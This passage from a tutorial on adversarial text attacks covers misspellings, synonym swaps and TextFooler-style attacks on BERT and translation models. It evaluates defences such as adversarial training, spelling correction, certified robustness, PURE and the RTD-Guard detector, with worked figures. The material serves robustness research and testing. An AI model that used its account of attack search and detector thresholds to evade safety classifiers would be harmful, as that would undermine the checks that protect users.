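The tester chooses a threshold of 0.95, but 15% of the accepted examples in the second half, which contains new texts, are unfair. The good result on the first half was partly luck, so the threshold has to be checked on the second half. Because only 60 texts were accepted, the 15% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

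The second half also gives the tester a way to correct the success rate for both kinds of mistake. Suppose the attack has a success rate of 20% after the filter removes every text below 0.95. Of those successes, 85% are fair, but the filter kept only 51 of the 78 fair texts, or 65%. The estimated rate of fair successes is

0.20 × 0.85 / 0.65 ≈ 26%

This correction works only if the filter is applied after the search. If the tester builds the threshold into the attack, the search will continue until it finds texts that score above 0.95, and a larger share of these may be unfair than in the original sample. Readers then need to check a new sample of successful attacks. The tester should also repeat the calibration for each kind of change, since a cosine of 0.95 may be too strict for typing errors and too lenient for a single word swapped for its opposite in a long review.

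## Using the examples to make systems more robust

Adversarial training adds changed texts to the data a model learns from. Each changed text x̂ gets the label or translation y that belongs to its original x, and training minimises a mixture of two losses:

(1 − α) · loss(x, y) + α · loss(x̂, y)

The weight α runs from 0, which is ordinary training, to 1, where the model never sees an unchanged text.

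### When the old label teaches an error

The same y appears in both terms, so the formula is only right if changing the input doesn't change the correct output. For the textbook sentiment classifier from the first section, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to y. With α = 0.5, pairing "The film was great" with "The film was graet" gives a mixed loss of 0.14. Pairing it with "The film was awful", still labelled "positive", gives 1.91. Training changes the weights most where the loss is steepest, so the reversed review has more influence than the misspelled one and pushes the classifier towards treating "awful" as positive.

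Michel and colleagues tested this on word-based LSTM translators. During training, they changed three words in each source sentence, using either CharSwap's misspellings or their unconstrained word swaps. They chose all three changes from a single gradient calculation, so training took less than twice as long as usual. The table shows results for French-to-English translation. Damage is the relative percentage decrease in target chrF when CharSwap is used to attack the trained model.

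| Training | α | chrF on unchanged test set | Damage from CharSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 55.67 | 23.60 |
| CharSwap | 1 | 55.60 | 15.72 |
| CharSwap | 0.5 | 55.88 | 16.08 |
| Unconstrained | 1 | 53.39 | 25.67 |
| Unconstrained | 0.5 | 55.55 | 24.92 |

Czech and German showed the same pattern. Michel and colleagues attribute the drop to 53.39 to training pairs whose translation no longer fits the source, such as "construisant faire cela ?" ("building do this?") paired with "Why do this?". At α = 0.5 the model is also trained on the correct pairs, and most of the drop disappears.

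The last column is weaker evidence about meaning, because the model trained on CharSwap was tested on the same attack. A word-based translator also treats all misspellings alike, so this training may have taught the model little more than how to translate a sentence with an unknown word in it. The paper doesn't test a model trained on good synonyms against misspellings, which would have helped separate the effect of preserving meaning from the effect of training on the test attack.

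### Old examples and fresh attacks

Morris and colleagues found no such benefit for a BERT classifier of film reviews. They attacked all 9,595 training reviews with TextFooler, once with its original loose constraints and once with their strict ones. The loose attack produced 7,382 examples and the strict attack 825, and they added each set to a separate copy of the training data. They trained five models on each version, using different random seeds, and ran both attacks on 1,000 test reviews. Neither set changed robustness significantly. The loose examples slightly lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews and the strict ones slightly raised it.

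Alzantot and colleagues had also found no effect, while Jin and colleagues had reported a gain. Morris and colleagues saw robustness vary considerably between seeds, and even between passes through the data, so they suspect the reported gain was a lucky result from training only one model of each kind. But their own experiment doesn't settle whether valid examples help, because the strict set added less than 9% to the training data, which may have been too little.

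The figures for TextBugger look much better. After Li and colleagues retrained their classifiers with 2,000 adversarial texts, only 11.0% to 28.0% of the adversarial texts still worked. But those texts came from a search against the old model, so the figures don't show how well a new search would do. Retraining shifts a model's weak points even when it doesn't reduce their number. Suppose the attack fools a classifier on 90 of 100 reviews, and the retrained classifier gets 75 of those 90 texts right. Only 17% of the old examples still work, but a new search might find misspellings that fool the retrained classifier on 80 of the 100 reviews.

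Li and colleagues' transfer results show that the low figures are weak evidence. The last column below shows how well texts built on the other two kinds of model worked against a classifier that had no adversarial training.

| Classifier (IMDB reviews) | Texts built on it, before retraining | Adversarial texts, after retraining | Texts built on other models, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.2% | 28.0% | 28.8% to 28.9% |
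| CNN | 90.5% | 15.7% | 20.3% to 23.8% |
| LSTM | 86.7% | 11.6% | 14.5% to 21.2% |

For logistic regression, adversarial training reduced the number of successful attacks about as much as switching to adversarial texts made for a different model. It helped the neural networks somewhat more, but this comparison is rough. A proper control would be to retrain the same classifier on ordinary data from a new random start and count how many of the old adversarial texts still fool it. Li and colleagues also don't say whether any of the 2,000 texts used for training were also used for testing.

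They describe the effect on ordinary accuracy as small. On IMDB, accuracy rose by 1.4 points for logistic regression but fell by 2.1 points for the LSTM and 4.1 for the CNN, which are large losses for an uncertain gain.

### Training on one kind of change and meeting another

Misspellings are easy to generate, so training on them would be useful if it also protected a model against synonym swaps. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They call DeepWordBug's misspellings unrealistic and the synonym swaps of TextFooler and PWWS realistic. They trained classifiers built on a small version of BERT for one pass through ordinary data and four through adversarial examples, then ran new attacks on the trained models.

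| Data | Training examples | Accuracy, unchanged text | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | None | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Misspellings | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Synonyms (TextFooler) | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| AG News | None | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
| AG News | Misspellings | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| AG News | Synonyms (TextFooler) | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

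Training on misspellings helped a little, and training on synonyms helped more. The ranking was the same on a third dataset, of tweets. Misspellings still helped less when the number of training passes was raised to 20, with up to four times as many misspelled examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that, in the classifier's internal representation, the misspelled examples were bunched together, while TextFooler's spread over a wider area that the misspelled ones never reached. The results depend on the task, however. In a parallel test on detecting network traffic from infected computers, unrealistic examples that take little computation to generate protected the model completely.

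Calling TextFooler "realistic" is generous. The label was based on a check with LanguageTool, which filtered out 87.4% of the misspelled texts but only 7.3% of the synonym ones, even though customers do make typing errors and readers often found that TextFooler's swaps changed the meaning. These changes in meaning also affect the scores. If TextFooler turns "riveting" into "baffling", the experiment still counts "positive" as the right answer, so a model can raise its accuracy under attack by learning to ignore words that matter. The table does show that training on misspellings carries over poorly to word swaps, but it doesn't include the reverse test.

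*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* found similar gaps in February 2026 for models that rank search results or score a language model's answers. Training against gradient-guided word swaps, or against small shifts in the embeddings, did not reliably help against attacks that inserted content into a text. Training on inserted content helped most against these attacks, but usually carried over less well to small edits. Training on paraphrases had weak and inconsistent effects and sometimes made ranking models less robust. Several of these methods improved both robustness and performance on unchanged text.

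### Correcting the spelling first

A spelling corrector repairs the text before it reaches the model, so the model itself doesn't have to change. Li and colleagues ran TextBugger's texts through a context-aware spelling checker from Microsoft. On IMDB reviews, the attack's success rate against five systems fell from 70.1–100% to 20.8–32.2%. On the shorter Rotten Tomatoes snippets, it fell to 28.6–38.2%. The systems date from 2018 and the texts were finished before they were corrected, so these results share the weakness of testing on old examples.

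The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the word substitutions. "The patch is dull" contains no spelling mistake, so a checker would have to detect that the sentence comes from a film review to change "patch" back to "plot". A checker can also turn a harmless typo into a different word, for example by changing "graet" to "greet" instead of "great".

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a neural network to predict the intended words in a sentence that may contain misspellings. They trained it on words with random letters added, dropped or swapped, and on keyboard slips. Changing a single well-chosen character per review cut a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Running the reviews through this network first raised accuracy back to 75%, more than either adversarial training or ordinary spelling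 checkers achieved.

The recogniser that restored the most words didn't always give the most robust system. Robustness also depends on what Pruthi and colleagues call sensitivity, roughly the number of different outputs the recogniser gives for different misspellings of one word. If "awfl", "afwul" and "awfu1" come out as three different words, an attack has three chances to mislead the classifier, but it has only one if they all come out as the same neutral word, even though none was restored correctly.

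### Proving that no allowed change works

All the results so far depend on how well an attack searches. Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. For synonym swaps, *S-GBT* (2026) states the usual aim, which is to prove that the classifier's label stays the same however many words are swapped, as long as each word wᵢ is replaced only from its set of allowed replacements S(wᵢ). With four synonyms for each of 20 words, a review has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions, which is too many to test one by one.

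*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) applied interval bound propagation to text. This method computes a range that must contain the model's outputs for all allowed word substitutions. For example, a simple classifier might give each word a score, add the scores, and answer "negative" if the total is below zero. The example sentence here is "The story is dull and the jokes are weak", and the scores are invented.

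| Part of the sentence | Allowed words and their scores | Range |
|---|---|---|
| dull | dull −2.0, boring −2.2, flat −1.2 | −2.2 to −1.2 |
| weak | weak −1.5, feeble −1.3, flimsy −0.6 | −1.5 to −0.6 |
| everything else | no replacements, 0.8 in total | 0.8 |
| Total | nine possible sentences | −2.9 to −1.0 |

The highest possible total is −1.0, so all nine sentences get the label "negative". The program needed only the lowest and highest score for each word.

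The same calculation runs through every layer of a neural network, and the ranges become too wide. Suppose two parts of a network compute the same number, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the interval method treats the two numbers as unrelated and gives a range of −2 to 2. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* makes the ranges much tighter by training the network to keep the upper bound on its loss low. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) does the same for changed characters as well as synonyms. But *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found the method unusable on BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. Its own method, which relies on random noise, reached a certified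 robustness of 90.58% on Yelp reviews and 76.45% on IMDB.

Certificates based on random noise can do without a list of synonyms. *AdaptDel* (2025) covers every text within a given number of edits. It classifies many copies of the text, each with words deleted at random, and gives the label that most copies get. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives a bound for this kind of classifier. If p is the share of copies labelled "positive", each word is deleted with probability d, and someone replaces r words, the new share p′ satisfies

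p − (1 − dʳ) ≤ p′ ≤ p + (1 − dʳ)

The deletions remove all r replaced words with probability dʳ, and what remains is then identical to a copy of the original. Only the other copies can get a different label. With d = 0.9 and five replaced words, dʳ is 0.59, so the share of "positive" copies can fall by at most 0.41. If p was 0.95, at least 54% of the copies are still "positive" and the label cannot change. With six replaced words the bound drops to 48%, which is less than half, so the label is no longer guaranteed.

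However, the classifier receives only one word in ten. That may be enough in a 200-word review, but a nine-word sentence shrinks to about one word. AdaptDel therefore varies the deletion rate from text to text. Running the model on many copies is also slow. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies language models against word substitutions, generated 1,000 altered copies of each input.

A certificate guarantees nothing about changes outside the set it covers. In the interval example, suppose "dreary" has a score of −0.1 and isn't on the list for "dull". The classifier then gives "The story is dreary and the jokes are flimsy" a total score of 0.1 and labels it "positive". Any reader would call the sentence negative, but the certificate is still mathematically correct because it doesn't cover that substitution.

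Synonym lists can also contain opposites or synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. This can happen both in S-GBT, which builds its lists from nearest neighbours in an embedding space, and in CluCERT, which starts from WordNet and adds embedding neighbours and specialist vocabulary. If a word's opposite is on its list, a certificate proves that the classifier gives the same label to the sentences with either word, even though that label is wrong for one of them. Certificates that cover any edit always have this fault. For example, a guarantee that no single replacement can change the label of "The film was great" also covers "The film was awful".

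### Removing the dominant direction from the embeddings

In July 2025, *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* proposed a method called PURE that needs neither adversarial examples nor a list of synonyms. It works on the vectors that a model such as BERT produces for the words of a text in its last layer. These vectors tend to share one dominant direction, strongly associated with very common words. If X is the table of word vectors, with one row per word, and v₁ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, PURE subtracts each word's component along it:

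X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

For example, if the dominant direction is (1, 0), the vectors (3, 1) and (4, −1) become (0, 1) and (0, −1). Parameter-free attention then combines the rows into one vector for the whole text, and the classifier trains as usual. The idea is that an attack has less to exploit when no single direction dominates.

On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, PURE raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4%, under TextBugger from 30.4% to 47.2%, and under PWWS from 13.8% to 36.0%. Accuracy on unchanged sentences fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. On another dataset, training took about 1.2 times as long as normal and running the model took 1.1 times as long. In the same paper, adding up to four adversarial examples per sentence to the SST2 training data also improved robustness, contrary to what Morris and colleagues found on similar reviews, but the gains levelled off and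 never matched PURE's.

The subtraction step that gives PURE its name raised accuracy under TextFooler only to 10.3% when used alone, while the attention step alone raised it to 16.1%. The two together did far better than either. Part of the gain comes from randomness, since PURE finds the dominant direction with a fast, randomized approximation. With the exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler was 24.5% instead of 30.4%. The paper speculates that the unpredictability makes an effective attack harder to construct. If so, some of the improvement comes from making the model's errors harder to find rather than reducing their number.

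PURE was much less effective for Qwen2.5, a more recent language model that generates text. Removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1% but did not improve it under TextBugger or PWWS. Removing three directions raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%, and removing five lowered accuracy on unchanged text by almost six points. The paper tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about the large models of late 2026.

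### Detecting replaced words

A system can also look for signs that someone has altered a text and hold it back. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a model called ELECTRA that already has the right skill. Its training consisted of reading sentences in which another model had replaced some of the words, and deciding for each word whether it was original. The detector uses it in four steps:

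1. ELECTRA gives every word a probability of being a replacement.
2. The detector hides the five most suspicious words.
3. It asks the classifier for its confidence in the label it first gave, with and without those words.
4. It squares the difference and raises an alarm if the result is above 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

In one example, the classifier correctly labeled a news item about an email scam as science and technology. After an attack changed the words "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", it labeled the item "World" with a confidence of 0.54. When the suspicious words were hidden, the label returned to science and technology with a confidence of 0.96, so the confidence in "World" had dropped by at least 0.5. The squared difference is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

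Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on news items, film reviews and restaurant reviews altered by four word-swapping attacks, including Morris and colleagues' strict version of TextFooler. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered texts, it caught 96.3% to 100% of the altered ones. A detector based on GPT-2's perplexity caught 13.9% to 69.5%. Checking a text requires only two queries to the classifier and no access to its parameters. Checking 2,444 news items took 35.3 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for the classifier alone.

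A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for most uses. If a shop received 10,000 reviews and 100 of them were altered, the detector would catch about 98 of those but also flag 990 ordinary reviews, so only 9% of its alarms would be right. The tests covered word swaps but not misspellings, and ELECTRA works only in English, so other languages would need their own detectors. An alarm also doesn't show what a review means, so the shop would still need a classifier that can handle customers' misspellings, such as "graet".

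### Testing a defence

Accuracy on unchanged text is the first thing to check, because a defence can gain robustness by giving up some of that accuracy. The PURE experiments tested DNE, a defence designed around synonym swaps, on MRPC, where a model judges whether two news sentences mean the same. DNE had the best accuracy under the TextFooler attack, at 22.0% against 2.3% for ordinary training, but its accuracy on unchanged pairs was only 73.0%, compared with 84.4% for ordinary training.

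The two models should label the same texts, so that the tester can count the texts on which they disagree. Suppose that on 1,000 reviews the defended model gets 40 wrong that the old one gets right, and 25 right that the old one gets wrong. The net loss is 15 reviews, or 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 1.96 × √65 / 1,000 ≈ 1.6 points. The loss could still be due to chance, and the tester needs more reviews to find out. Since results depend so much on the random seed, the comparison should also cover several copies of each model trained with different seeds.

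At least one attack should make a kind of change the defence wasn't built for. DNE fails this check as well. On the same sentence pairs, its accuracy was 4.7% under TextBugger, which also misspells words, hardly better than the 3.3% for ordinary training. A tester who has trained a model on typing errors should try synonyms and whole-sentence rewordings, and save one type of change until all design decisions are made.

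The attack also has to be rerun from scratch against the whole system that users would interact with. If that system includes a spelling corrector and a detector as well as the classifier, the attack's search should use the combined output of all three, and an attack succeeds if the final answer is wrong and the detector doesn't flag the text. Adversarial texts generated against the classifier alone can't measure this, which is a gap in the published results for both TextBugger's spelling checker and RTD-Guard. The attack should run under the same constraints and with the same number of queries on the old and new systems. If the defence includes a random step, as PURE does, the report should include the result with that step turned off.

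Readers need to check whether the successful attacks on both systems preserve meaning, since a defence that blocks only invalid examples hasn't fixed anything. The tester should also include changes that ought to alter the answer, because a classifier that has learned to ignore small edits may classify "The film was graet" correctly and still call "The film was not great" positive.
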